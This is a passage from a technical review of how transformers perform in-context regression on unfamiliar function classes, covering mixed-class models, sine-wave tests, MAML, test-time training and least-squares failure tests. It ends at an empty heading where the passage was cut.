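Wang and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks. They tested it on four classes that were absent from the mixture:

- square-root functions, which apply a square root to each coordinate before weighting it
- cubic functions, which cube each coordinate
- sums of a linear and a quadratic function
- two-layer networks with sigmoid units, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

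(As written, the square-root function has no real value for negative inputs, which are half of a standard normal distribution, so the experiment presumably used absolute values or something similar.)

On each of the four, the mixed model's error was close to that of whichever single-class model did best. Wang and colleagues call this a "low-test-error preference". They argue that a model with several function classes available uses the one that fits the prompt with the lowest error, even when none is correct.

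Their experiment doesn't really test the choice, because the same class did best every time. Another version of the paper reports that the model trained on ReLU networks was the best of the three on all four targets. A mixed model that treated every unfamiliar prompt as a ReLU network, without comparing errors, would have produced the same results.

Training on a mixture of only linear and quadratic functions would be more informative. On cubic targets, the best linear fit has 40% of the error of always predicting zero, and the best quadratic fit has 100%. On linear-plus-quadratic targets, the linear fit has 75% and the quadratic fit has 25%. A model that selects the class with the lower error would therefore behave like a linear learner on cubic targets and like a quadratic learner on linear-plus-quadratic targets.

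### The theorem behind the preference

Wang and colleagues also support the preference with a theorem. It uses a setting from Lin and Lee (2024), in which the training prompts come from several groups of noisy linear functions. Each group has its own typical weight vector and its own typical location for the inputs. The best possible predictor estimates the weights separately for each group, then averages the estimates according to how plausible each group is after the prompt. For two groups α and β, the ratio of their shares in this average is

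share(α)/share(β) = (π_α/π_β)·exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w),

where π_α and π_β are the groups' frequencies in training. Ψ_μ compares the groups' input locations with the inputs in the prompt, and Ψ_w compares their weight vectors with the outputs. Lin and Lee had already shown that on long prompts Ψ_μ favors the group with the closer inputs. The new theorem states that if α's typical weight vector has a lower average squared error on the context examples than β's, then Ψ_w is not negative. When α also has the closer inputs, a long prompt can't lower its share relative to β. The "test error" in the name is thus the error on the examples in the prompt, which the model can see, and not the error on the query.

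The proof relies on conditions that Wang and colleagues describe as mild, but they are very restrictive:

1. For every example, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ is at least 1. This is impossible with more than one input dimension, because xxᵀ has rank one and all its other eigenvalues are zero.
2. The matrices xxᵀ for the T examples add up to exactly T times the identity, so the inputs cover all directions equally.
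3. A certain average that involves the outputs and the difference between the two weight vectors is not negative.

In one dimension, conditions 1 and 2 together force every input to be 1 or −1.

The conclusion can still hold without the impossible condition. When the inputs are perfectly balanced, a weight vector's squared error on the examples is a constant plus the vector's squared distance from the least-squares solution. A group's plausibility falls as this distance grows, so a group with lower error has a larger share.

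Even when corrected, the theorem explains little about the mixed model. All of the theorem's groups contain linear functions, so it describes a choice between ranges of weights, not between linear functions, quadratic functions and networks. The choice also matters less as the prompt gets longer, because the weights in each group can vary around the typical vector, so with enough examples every group's estimate approaches the same least-squares solution.

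Wang and colleagues checked the theorem numerically with four groups of linear functions in three dimensions and a ReLU network as the target. Groups with lower errors received larger shares. When they varied the input locations instead, groups with closer inputs received larger shares. Both checks used the exact formula for the best predictor, so they don't test whether a trained transformer follows the theorem.

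### More functions of the same kind

Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on a limited set of linear functions starts to handle all linear functions once the set exceeds roughly 16,000 to 33,000 weight vectors. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on more linear functions also helps with other function classes. They trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 linear weight vectors and tested them on quadratic functions and ReLU networks, but the larger sets brought no improvement.

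A correct linear learner would give the same result. Its best fit to a ReLU network leaves half of the error no matter how many linear functions it has seen, and on quadratic targets it can't do better than predicting zero. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against the idea that these models learned a general procedure for linear functions. It also doesn't conflict with *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, where greater variety helped models generalize to linear functions outside the trained range.

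In a related set of experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical outputs with labels. They computed w·x for each input, multiplied it by 0.4, rounded down and added a number s that stayed fixed within a prompt. The label was the vector at that position in a fixed list. A model has to work out which inputs share a label and then copy the label from a matching example. The models were trained on s from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 or 100 to 2,000. Those trained on wider ranges did better with unfamiliar labels, and the widest range gave good results even on labels from 3,000 to 3,100.

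When a quadratic function replaced w·x at test time, the wider range no longer helped, even though the correct labels still appeared among the examples. This is also consistent with a linear learner, because a quadratic function has no linear part, so a linear estimate gives no useful information about which examples match the query. Training on many labels improved only the copying of new labels, which is a separate skill from learning a new function.

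### Later studies that support or dispute the result

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) dispute that transformers run a regression algorithm at all. They trained 12-layer models on polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. In one test on linear functions, they multiplied all the outputs in a prompt by a factor. A least squares prediction would grow by the same factor, but the transformers' predictions grew more slowly, and the gap widened as the factor increased.

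This is a serious problem for the claim that the models compute least squares on any data, but less of one for the cross-class results, because those tests may have changed the scale very little. Under Wang and colleagues' definitions, quadratic outputs are typically about 1.7 times as large as linear ones, and Garg and colleagues' model stayed accurate when the target function's weights doubled. A transformer could follow least squares closely, including its peak, on outputs of familiar size and still fail on much larger ones.

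Naim and colleagues also tested polynomial degrees that were missing from training. Some models trained on widely spaced degrees, such as 1, 3 and 5, improved on the degrees in between, but higher degrees remained difficult. The models were trained on one degree after another and could forget earlier ones, so these results don't cleanly measure how well a model handles a new degree.

Most comparisons of individual predictions use familiar functions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gave a small linear-attention transformer 50 fixed examples and 100 evenly spaced queries from −3 to 3, and its outputs closely followed the least-squares line. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* found the same with queries from −4 to 4. Both used linear data. The closest comparison for a model tested on other functions comes from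 Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose model was trained only on linear functions and made predictions that roughly followed the line of best fit.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, traced such curves for sine waves, but with models that had also trained on them. They trained a GPT-2 model on multiples of five single waves: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. After 39 examples, they moved the query across the whole input range and recorded each prediction. The curves matched the single waves closely but missed most sums of two or more. A second model trained on the same waves, except that sin x + sin 2x took the place of sin 3x. These are the average squared errors with 31 to 40 examples:

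| Target | Trained on single waves | Trained with one sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.040 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin 2x + cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| sin x + sin 2x | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that a transformer fits the best function from its training class. If the class consists of all weighted sums of the five waves, least squares would fit every target in the table exactly, and the first model clearly didn't. If the class contains only single waves, the best choice would leave a large error on every sum, including sin x + cos x, but the model's error on that sum was about 23 times lower than on sin x + sin 2x. The model apparently learned to combine waves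 of the same frequency to some extent, though no training function required it, and mostly failed to combine waves of different frequencies.

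## Models trained on sine waves, and where they stop working

Transformers predict sine waves very accurately when training includes them, as the last table shows. A model can fit waves and lines with nearly the same method. Training fixes a set of functions of the input, called features, and the examples in the prompt determine how much weight each feature gets. If a model works this way, we can calculate which unfamiliar functions it should and shouldn't be able to fit.

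### Features and a linear fit

With features φ₁(x), …, φₘ(x), the predictor has the form

ŷ = a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₘφₘ(x) = a·φ(x).

Least squares finds the weights as before, with feature values in place of the raw inputs:

â = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy,

where Φ has one row of feature values per context example. The prediction is linear in the weights a, but it can be any curve in x that the features allow.

Waves of a single frequency need only two features, because

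A·sin(x + ρ) = (A cos ρ)·sin x + (A sin ρ)·cos x.

Every amplitude A and phase ρ (the amount by which the wave is shifted) corresponds to one pair of weights, and two exact examples are generally enough to find that pair. For the five sine points from the first section, least squares with these features gives weights of 1 and 0. At the input 3, it correctly predicts 0.14, while the best line predicted 1.29.

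A gradient step can also fit the weights. One step from zero predicts (η/n) Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), so each example's output counts in proportion to φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), a measure of similarity known as a kernel. For the features sin x and cos x, the kernel is

sin xᵢ sin x + cos xᵢ cos x = cos(x − xᵢ).

Examples close to the query get positive weight, and those half a wavelength away get negative weight. With many examples spread evenly between −π and π, a step size of 2 reproduces the wave exactly.

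In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a trained model fits sine waves in this way. Each task was a wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the prompt held ten examples with inputs between −5 and 5. The model turned each input-output pair into 40 numbers and passed them through a small network with 160 hidden units, followed by a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues treated the last of the 40 numbers as the output to fit and the other 39 as features.

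A second model had the same design as this one, except that its attention layer was fixed to perform exactly one gradient step, so training could change only its features. The two models reached the same error. Their predictions were very similar both before and after the attention layer used the examples, and so were the slopes of their curves. The first model's attention layer, which was trained freely, seems to have learned roughly the same gradient step.

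This evidence is weaker than the one-layer linear result, in which the trained parameters matched the construction. Both sine models started from the same random parameters, which could explain part of the resemblance. The small network also processed each example's output along with its input, so its features did not depend on x alone. The reported comparison used waves from the training distribution, so it doesn't show how either model handles an unfamiliar wave.

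### Features built by attention

Attention can also build the features itself. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, constructed a transformer whose early attention layers compute the powers 1, x, x², …, x^d for every example and for the query, without any error. A final layer of linear attention then predicts

ŷ = ((1/n) Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ))·S⁻¹φ(x), with S = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ].

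The matrix S is an average over the input distribution, and the model stores the inverse of S in its parameters. The last step is therefore sensitive to the scale of the inputs, like a single gradient step, and high powers of x would make it more sensitive.

The construction also needs more attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) as the prompt grows. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a practical model almost certainly needs fewer. They trained models on degree-4 polynomials and found that ordinary softmax transformers did about as well as their design. Models with only linear attention improved less as the prompts got longer and the training set grew.

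The upper bound on the error has three terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of context examples n grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training prompts grows. The third is proportional to δ², where δ is a limit on how far a target function can be from the nearest polynomial of degree d, and it doesn't shrink with more examples or more training prompts. Because this is only an upper bound, proving that the error stays that high requires a separate, short calculation.

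### Targets outside the features

Suppose the features are fixed, and split the target function into f = g + r, where g is the best fit that the features allow and r is the remainder. As with the best line through a sine, the remainder is uncorrelated with every feature: E[r·φⱼ] = 0. For any weights a, the expected error is then

E[(f − a·φ)²] = E[r²] + E[(g − a·φ)²].

There is no cross term, because g − a·φ is a combination of features. More examples improve the weights, which lowers the second term, but the first term doesn't depend on the weights. The error of 0.196 that a perfect linear learner makes on sin x is the special case where x is the only feature.

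The table shows the error of the best possible fit as a share of the error from always predicting zero. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Target | Feature x | Features 1, x, …, x⁴ | Features sin πx, cos πx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, y = x | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| One wave, sin πx | 39% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Two waves, sin 2πx | 85% | 71% | 100% |
| Three waves, sin 3πx | 93% | 82% | 100% |

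Features that work perfectly for one frequency can be useless for another. The polynomial column shows that the choice of frequency matters when designing a sine test, because a model trained on polynomials could pass with one wave in the input range and fail with two.

The calculation assumes that the features stay fixed and depend only on the input. A transformer with many layers could instead use its early layers to estimate a wave's frequency from the examples, then use later layers to build the matching feature. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces anything this flexible.

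In *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) studied what trained attention layers compute. They wrote the prediction as Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ, where the kernel K sets the weight of each example. Their training functions had five inputs but varied along only two hidden directions, shared by every task. After training, they compared the last layer's attention scores with several kernels on prompts of 16 examples.

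For nonlinear functions, the average correlation was 0.76 with a Gaussian kernel that measures distance only along the two hidden directions, and 0.39 with one that uses all five dimensions. The model had evidently learned which directions to ignore. For linear functions, the correlation was 0.66 with a linear kernel restricted to the hidden directions and 0.64 with the restricted Gaussian kernel, so the scores hardly distinguish a linear fit from a local average.

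That distinction matters on unfamiliar functions because a local average has different limits from a linear fit on a few fixed features. If an example's weight is proportional to exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/h²), then with many evenly spread examples the average turns sin kx into exp(−k²h²/4)·sin kx. With h = 0.5, it keeps 94% of the height of sin x but only 21% of the height of sin 5x, and the flattening increases gradually with frequency. A local average also fails completely on functions that vary only along directions it ignores, where it predicts roughly the same value everywhere. Shen and colleagues call the kernel adaptive because training fits it to the directions that the tasks share, but this doesn't imply that it would adapt to new directions in the prompt.

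### Choosing between lines and waves

Yadlowsky and colleagues gave their models a harder sine task, in which the frequency varied as well. They used the 9.5-million-parameter design of Garg and colleagues and trained it for a million steps on batches of 1,024 prompts, or about a billion prompts in total. The inputs were single numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each wave had the form

f(x) = β·cos(2πωx),

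with β drawn from a standard normal distribution and ω from a Gamma(6, 1/6) distribution, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. No pair of fixed features covers all of these waves, since a change in frequency changes the feature itself and not just its weight.

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one model only on lines through the origin, a second only on sine waves, and a third on an even mixture in which each prompt came from either a line or a wave. To see what the models had fitted, they held the examples fixed, moved the query across the input range and plotted the predictions. The mixture model fitted both lines and waves well, even though the prompt had no label to identify the class.

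The numerical evidence for this skill comes from a related experiment in 20 dimensions. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of dense linear functions, which use all 20 weights, and sparse ones, which use only two. Each prompt held 16 examples, which is too few to recover a dense function but plenty to recover a sparse one with a method that exploits sparsity. On dense functions, even least squares leaves about 20% of the error from always predicting zero. The model trained on the mixture was about as accurate on each class as a model trained on that class alone, while the single-class models did poorly on each other's class.

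On very sparse or very dense functions, the mixture model's individual predictions were almost identical to those of the matching specialist. On functions with about four nonzero weights, they fell between those of the two specialists. A predictor that averages the two methods' predictions, weighted by how plausible each class is, would behave in much the same way.

The near-optimal choice between classes depends on the model's size as well as its training data. A model with 1.2 million parameters matched the largest one on dense functions but did much worse on sparse ones, and a model with 0.2 million did poorly on both.

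### Sums of a line and a wave

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested the same mixture model on weighted sums of a line and a cosine, varying the weights from almost all line to almost all cosine. Near either end, the predictions were reasonable because a single trained class fitted the examples well. In the middle, where both parts mattered, the predictions were erratic and didn't follow the examples.

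It helps to work out what a sensible learner would do here. Take the function c·x + (1 − c)·cos(2πx), with standard normal inputs. A model that fitted both parts together would predict it perfectly. A model that could only choose one class would compare two fits:

- The best line is c·x, which leaves an error of about (1 − c)²/2.
- The best fit from the wave class is (1 − c)·cos(2πx), which leaves an error of c².

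At equal weights, fitting a line leaves an error of 0.125 and fitting a wave leaves 0.25, while always predicting zero gives 0.375. A model that chose the better class would therefore fit a line, removing two thirds of the error from predicting zero, and would switch to the wave once c dropped below about 0.41. Neither fit is erratic, so the mixture model was neither combining the classes correctly nor choosing the better one. This is hard to reconcile with the preference for the better-fitting class that Wang and colleagues reported for their mixed model.

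The failure is partly excusable because the training data had no noise, and no line or wave passes exactly through examples from such a sum. These prompts therefore have zero probability under the training distribution, so even an optimal predictor has no defined answer for them. But they also have zero probability for the model trained only on lines, and its predictions still roughly followed the line of best fit. That model had apparently learned a procedure that works even when no exact fit exists. Adding waves to the training data seems to have made the learned procedure more fragile, at least on these prompts.

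Yadlowsky and colleagues say they found similar results with noise in the training outputs, but they don't specify whether this includes the results on sums. If it does, the excuse no longer holds, because noise gives every prompt some probability. On a long prompt, the optimal predictor would then mostly follow whichever class had the lower squared error. The paper also shows the wave experiments only as plots for a few prompts, without average errors, so we can't say how often the erratic predictions occur or how large they are.

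### Frequencies outside the trained range

Another test kept the form of the function and changed only its frequency. The models handled fairly rare frequencies well but deteriorated sharply at frequencies that training had hardly included. Yadlowsky and colleagues put the limits at 0.01 and 5 and estimate that about 100 of the billion training prompts fell outside them. That estimate is an upper bound. The Gamma distribution of training frequencies gives about 23 such prompts, practically all of them above 5, and only about a 6% chance of even one below 0.01.

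At the low end of the frequency range, the examples come from an almost constant function. With ω = 0.01, the cosine stays within 2% of its maximum for all inputs between −3 and 3. Such a function differs from both the typical waves in training and the lines, which all pass through the origin.

Failure at high frequencies is stronger evidence of what the model learned. The target still belongs to the trained class, unlike a sine wave given to a linear learner. Only β and ω are unknown, and three exact examples are generally enough to determine both, so a procedure that estimated the frequency would work as well at 6 as at 1. Frequencies near 6 are about a billion times less likely than those near 1 under the training distribution, but exact examples outweigh that difference because a wave with the wrong frequency can't reproduce them. The failure therefore shows that the model had not learned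 a procedure that works for waves of every frequency.

The model could still have learned a sound procedure for a narrower class of functions. All but 0.3% of the training waves have frequencies below 2.5. On inputs between −3 and 3, roughly 15 fixed features can closely approximate every cosine with a frequency below 2.5. A model that fitted weights to such features would do well on almost all of its training prompts but fail at a frequency of 6, because the features can't represent most of the target function there.

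An experimenter could tell these two accounts apart by plotting the error against the number of examples for prompts from the trained range. A model that estimates β and ω directly needs about three exact examples, whereas one that fits weights to 15 unconstrained features needs about 15. On fast waves, the fixed-feature model's error should also show a double-descent peak when the prompt holds about as many examples as there are features, and its predictions should be close to zero on very long prompts.

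All of these models took numbers directly as input. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to train a version that sorted the numbers into bins and treated each bin as a token, as a language model would, but training barely reduced its error.

### Amplitude, phase and frequency in meta-learning

Researchers had tested sine waves outside the training range before anyone applied transformers to these regression problems. The tests came from meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to learn from a few examples. One popular method there is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which doesn't fit the definition of an in-context learner because it changes the model's weights for every task. Training looks for starting weights θ from which a small amount of gradient descent on the examples gives good predictions. With one step, the new weights are

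θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the error on the examples and α is the step size. The network then predicts the query's output with θ′.

*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two learned models that take in the whole set of examples directly. SNAIL combines attention with convolutions, which process neighboring items in the sequence together. All three methods trained on sine waves with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and π, with five examples per task, and did about equally well on new waves from these ranges. Finn and Levine then tested amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. MAML's error stayed clearly lower than the other two methods' error as the waves moved further from the training range.

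Both tests stay inside the span of sin x and cos x. Doubling the amplitude only doubles the two weights. Moving the phase by π only reverses their signs, since sin(x + ρ + π) = −sin(x + ρ), so every wave in the phase test is a training wave turned upside down. Least squares on the two features would handle all of these waves perfectly. A model that gets them wrong, as SNAIL increasingly did, has not learned that procedure in a form that extends beyond its training range. (Squared error grows with amplitude even when the relative error stays the same, so the phase test is the cleaner of the two.)

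Models trained on sine waves of one frequency can fail when the frequency changes. In *Graph neural processes for molecules*, García-Ortegón, Seal and colleagues (2024) trained MAML and a conditional neural process on waves of the form A·sin(x − B). A conditional neural process is an in-context learner without attention. It turns each example into a vector, adds or averages the vectors, and predicts from the result with its weights fixed. Both methods predicted new waves of the trained frequency well, but when the frequency rose from 1 to 1.5, both suffered what García-Ortegón and colleagues call a "catastrophic loss of generalization".

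This is a very large change for a model that relies on the features sin x and cos x, although they present it as a small change to a simple function. If the inputs range from −5 to 5, as they did for von Oswald and colleagues, the best fit of these two features to a wave with frequency 1.5 has about 94% of the error of always predicting zero, whatever the phase. With only a few examples, least squares could easily do worse than predicting zero, as a linear fit does on quadratic targets.

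The frequency test can't show that either method learned a poor procedure, because a perfect learner for waves of frequency 1 would fail it too. The amplitude and phase tests are more informative, even though they look easier to pass, because a correct learner has to pass them.

### Whether explicit gradient descent generalizes further

MAML generalized further than the competing methods in amplitude and phase, plausibly because a short run of gradient descent resembles a linear fit on fixed features. When the weights change only a little, a network's output changes almost linearly with them, and each feature measures how strongly the output responds to one weight. The corrections from gradient descent are roughly proportional to the errors on the examples, so they grow with the size of the wave. A network with fixed weights need not respond to its examples this way. If this explanation is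 right, MAML should also fail on a new frequency after a few steps, as it did.

More steps allow the features themselves to change. Finn and Levine trained MAML with five gradient steps per task and found that further steps on the same five examples at test time kept improving its predictions, especially on waves outside the training range. They also trained an ordinary network to predict a wave from its amplitude and phase, but it easily overfitted when they adjusted it to unfamiliar waves. Both networks used gradient descent on the examples, so MAML's advantage must come partly from its starting weights.

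In the same paper, Finn and Levine also prove that a deep enough network, followed by a single gradient step, can approximate any learning procedure, even a very bad one, as long as the procedure ignores the order of its examples. So although explicit gradient descent makes it easier for training to find a procedure that generalizes beyond its training data, it doesn't guarantee one.

When there are very few examples, more gradient descent cannot determine which function produced them. Many smooth curves pass through the same five points, and a network with no bias toward waves of frequency 1.5 will not favor that wave over the other curves. Gradient descent can fit the examples from almost any function, but predicting accurately between them requires suitable features, many examples or both.

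### Updating the weights at test time

García-Ortegón and colleagues used the frequency experiment to introduce their main problem, predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins that differ from those in training. They worked with docking scores, which are computed estimates of binding strength. To improve predictions for a new protein, they first fine-tuned some of the neural process's weights on that protein's examples.

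The *Supplementary information for “Graph neural processes for molecules”* (2024) shows that fine-tuning helped most when the task was unfamiliar and there were many examples. For PGR, a protein whose scores correlate poorly with those of the training proteins, a model without fine-tuning explained 27% of the variation after 1,000 examples, and fine-tuning raised this to 45%. With only 20 examples, the figures were 19% and 20%. For PARP1, a protein similar to those in training, fine-tuning raised the figure only from 83% to 85%, even with 1,000 examples.

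This approach is called test-time training when it is applied to a transformer. The model updates some of its parameters on the prompt's examples before it predicts the query's output. The theory began with the linear case. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) reports that Gozeten and colleagues had analyzed a linear transformer with a single gradient step at test time and shown that this step can reduce the harm from a change in distribution.

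Kuwataka and Suzuki extended the theory to functions of the form y = σ(β·x) plus noise, where β is a direction in the input space and σ is a polynomial. Both can change from task to task, but all the directions must lie in one subspace with r dimensions, which the model learns during its original training. They analyzed a transformer with a single softmax attention layer followed by a small network. At test time, their method splits the examples into groups and proceeds in three stages:

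1. It finds a rough estimate u of the direction β, with the output of the original attention layer as a guide.
2. It improves u by gradient descent on the true outputs.
3. It gives the small network random internal weights and biases, then fits only its output weights by ridge regression.

They prove that, with probability at least 0.99, the error approaches the unavoidable noise level as the number of examples and the width of the small network grow. The number of examples needed depends on r but not on the full input dimension, and it doesn't rise steeply with the polynomial's degree. They note that existing theory for a similar transformer without test-time training assumes the same σ in every task and leaves an error that more examples don't remove.

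Stage 3 is again a linear fit on features. The final predictor is a sum of terms aⱼ·max(0, vⱼ(u·x) + bⱼ), where vⱼ, u and bⱼ are fixed before the method fits the weights aⱼ. These features make the fit flexible, because enough of these bent lines can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range. The final predictor also does not use the context examples once it has trained on them. The theorem is therefore more about a small network that learns a new function with help from a transformer than about in-context learning itself.

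The experiments gave less support to the theory's motivation. Kuwataka and Suzuki trained a two-layer GPT-2 model on functions of eight inputs that combined a fixed cubic term with a quartic term of varying size. On new functions from the same distribution, the model already adapted well through ordinary in-context learning, and test-time training barely helped. Kuwataka and Suzuki suggest that GPT-2 had learned to fit the varying polynomial during its original training, which the single-layer model in the theory can't do.

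Test-time training did much better when the size of the cubic term also varied, between 0.5 and 1.5 times its trained value, and its advantage grew with more examples. But this change is closer to the amplitude test than to the frequency test, because the new functions are still combinations of the same two terms. A model that fitted a weight to each term would have needed no update. Test-time training corrected a weakness in how the model handled familiar terms, but it required extra computation for every prompt.

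Sine waves are not polynomials, so the proof doesn't cover them, and these experiments didn't include them either. A fair test would take a model trained on waves of frequency 1, give it prompts of different lengths from a wave of frequency 1.5, and compare test-time training with a fresh network fitted to the same examples. If the fresh network did equally well, the improvement would come from the examples rather than from anything the transformer had learned about waves.

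## Failures on targets that are still linear

When the target function is linear and the outputs contain no noise, least squares recovers it exactly once the examples cover every direction in which the inputs vary, no matter how large the numbers are or where the inputs lie. If a model trained on linear functions gets other linear functions wrong under these conditions, it isn't computing least squares on those prompts. A model that fails on a sine wave may still be using least squares.

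Two properties of least squares are useful for designing such tests:

- Multiplying every output in the prompt by c multiplies the prediction by c, because the fitted weights ŵ are proportional to the outputs.
- Rotating or stretching all the inputs, including the query, leaves the prediction unchanged. If a matrix M turns each x into Mx, the fitted weights become M⁻ᵀŵ, and the two changes cancel.

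If the example outputs are all multiplied by a constant, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are multiplied by the same constant. Rescaling all the inputs, including the query, leaves the least-squares prediction unchanged but changes the other two. A model that fails a test in which only the size of the outputs changes is therefore using none of the three procedures on those prompts.

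### Inputs centered away from zero

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers with 12 and 16 layers on linear functions of ten inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At test time they moved the mean of every input to 2, which they called a mild shift, and then to 4, which they called a severe one. The transformers got gradually worse under the mild shift and failed under the severe one. A simpler network without attention was already erratic under the mild shift. Accuracy on familiar inputs did not predict which model would handle the shifts better.

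The mild shift raises the average squared length of an input from 10 to 50, and the severe shift raises it to 170. The average squared output rises by the same factors. The increase in the inputs is all along the direction in which the ten coordinates increase together. Their average square in that direction rises from 1 to 41 under the mild shift and to 161 under the severe one, while in every direction perpendicular to it the average square stays at 1. Least squares is unaffected, but a gradient step of fixed size would be far too large in the shifted direction.

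Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also proved that, for standard normal weights, the ideal predictor is ridge regression with λ equal to the variance of the noise. This holds for any distribution of inputs, but only for prompts that training could produce. Training could produce the shifted prompts too, since a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, but a typical input in the severe test is about e⁸⁰ times less likely than a typical training input, so mistakes there add practically nothing to the training error. A model can therefore be almost perfect in training without having learned anything about such inputs.

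### Inputs in directions absent from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead. They kept the standard 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, but projected every training input onto a random 10-dimensional subspace. The weights still varied in all 20 dimensions. They then tested the model on inputs from the training subspace, from the orthogonal subspace (the ten directions at right angles to it) and from the full space.

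Least squares recovers the function after 10 examples in either the training subspace or the orthogonal subspace, and after 20 in the full space. The transformer did well in the training subspace but badly in the other two tests, even though a problem in the orthogonal subspace is a rotated training problem.

Perhaps the model had learned to ignore the unfamiliar directions and run least squares on the rest of the input, which would be a sound procedure for its training data. It would then always predict zero in the orthogonal subspace, with an average squared error of 10. In the full space, the ignored half of each input would act like noise, and the error after 40 examples would be about 13.4, compared with 20 for always predicting zero.

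To check this, Hill and colleagues weighted each test input's part in the training subspace by t and its part in the orthogonal subspace by 1 − t. The transformer's error rose gradually as t fell from 1 to 0 and differed from the error of least squares on the projected inputs, so the model was not simply ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

Nothing in training taught the model to ignore input directions outside the training subspace. The first layer multiplies each input by a matrix of parameters, and training inputs from one subspace give almost no information about how that matrix should transform the other directions. So even if later layers contain a good procedure for ten-dimensional regression, they could still receive scrambled inputs.

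In a second version of the experiment, Hill and colleagues let the inputs vary in all 20 dimensions and confined the weights to a subspace. The results were nearly identical. The model predicted well for weights in the training subspace and poorly for weights in the orthogonal subspace. It had seen every input direction, so its first layer can't explain the poor predictions.

But in this version a correct learner would fail too, because the best predictor for the training data uses only weights in the training subspace. There is some evidence that the transformer had learned this restricted form of least squares. With training subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, its error leveled off after about 5 and 15 examples, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20. Hill and colleagues also estimated the weights implied by the model's predictions. On average, the part in the training subspace had length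 0.35 and the part in the orthogonal subspace 0.04.

So the claim in the paper's title holds for ordinary least squares, but the experiment with confined weights doesn't rule out a restricted version. The subspace tests are unusually hard because no training example has any component in the test directions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* found that varied training helps, but it used a milder shift.

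### Precision within the training range

Hill and colleagues also found that, on familiar prompts, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares once the examples outnumbered the unknown weights. They take this as a more basic sign that transformers do not emulate least squares.

The gap reflects the transformer's precision more than the type of procedure it uses. On noise-free data, exact least squares has only rounding error, so any approximation does far worse by comparison. Ridge regression is clearly a learning procedure, and it also fell several orders of magnitude short in the same comparison. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and λ = 1, exact ridge regression has about 0.004 times the error of always predicting zero, several times more than the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues measured for their transformer.

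Another of their results fits the idea of a learned procedure rather well. A transformer trained on noisy outputs and tested on clean ones performed about as well as ridge regression and worse than a transformer trained without noise. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's theorem predicts this for an ideal model.

### A signature in the internal vectors

Hill and colleagues then looked for a sign of the failure inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the vectors the transformer computed at the input positions, just before the final step that turns a vector into a prediction. They used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the vectors' length.

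On prompts from the training subspace, two directions accounted for most of the length, and they were nearly the same for every prompt. Hill and colleagues call these two directions a "spectral signature". On prompts from the orthogonal subspace or the full space, the length was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt. A transformer trained on the full space had the signature on prompts from both subspaces, so the signature depends on what the model saw in training and not on the subspace itself.

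The signature works fairly well as a warning sign. Hill and colleagues measured how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual ones and drew a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell inside it, compared with 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace. For the transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%.

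The signature is much weaker evidence about the learned procedure. The model outputs a single number at each position, so we would expect its last vectors to vary in only a few directions whatever method it used. The match with the usual directions had a correlation of −0.56 with the model's error, but that figure pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both match and error. It doesn't show that the signature predicts errors within either group.

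The two directions also hold only part of the answer. When Hill and colleagues removed everything else from the vectors, the full-space model's predictions changed by a mean square of 0.09. This is tiny compared with the average squared output of 20, but several times the error of about 0.012 that Garg and colleagues' similar model made with 40 examples. The remaining directions apparently contain the finer corrections.

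Hill and colleagues tried the same analysis on the language model Qwen3-4B, which had to decode words with every letter shifted along the alphabet. The model decoded 43% of words with the common shift of 13 and 10% with the rarer shift of 4, and its internal directions were less stable for the rarer shift. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

### Outputs ten times larger

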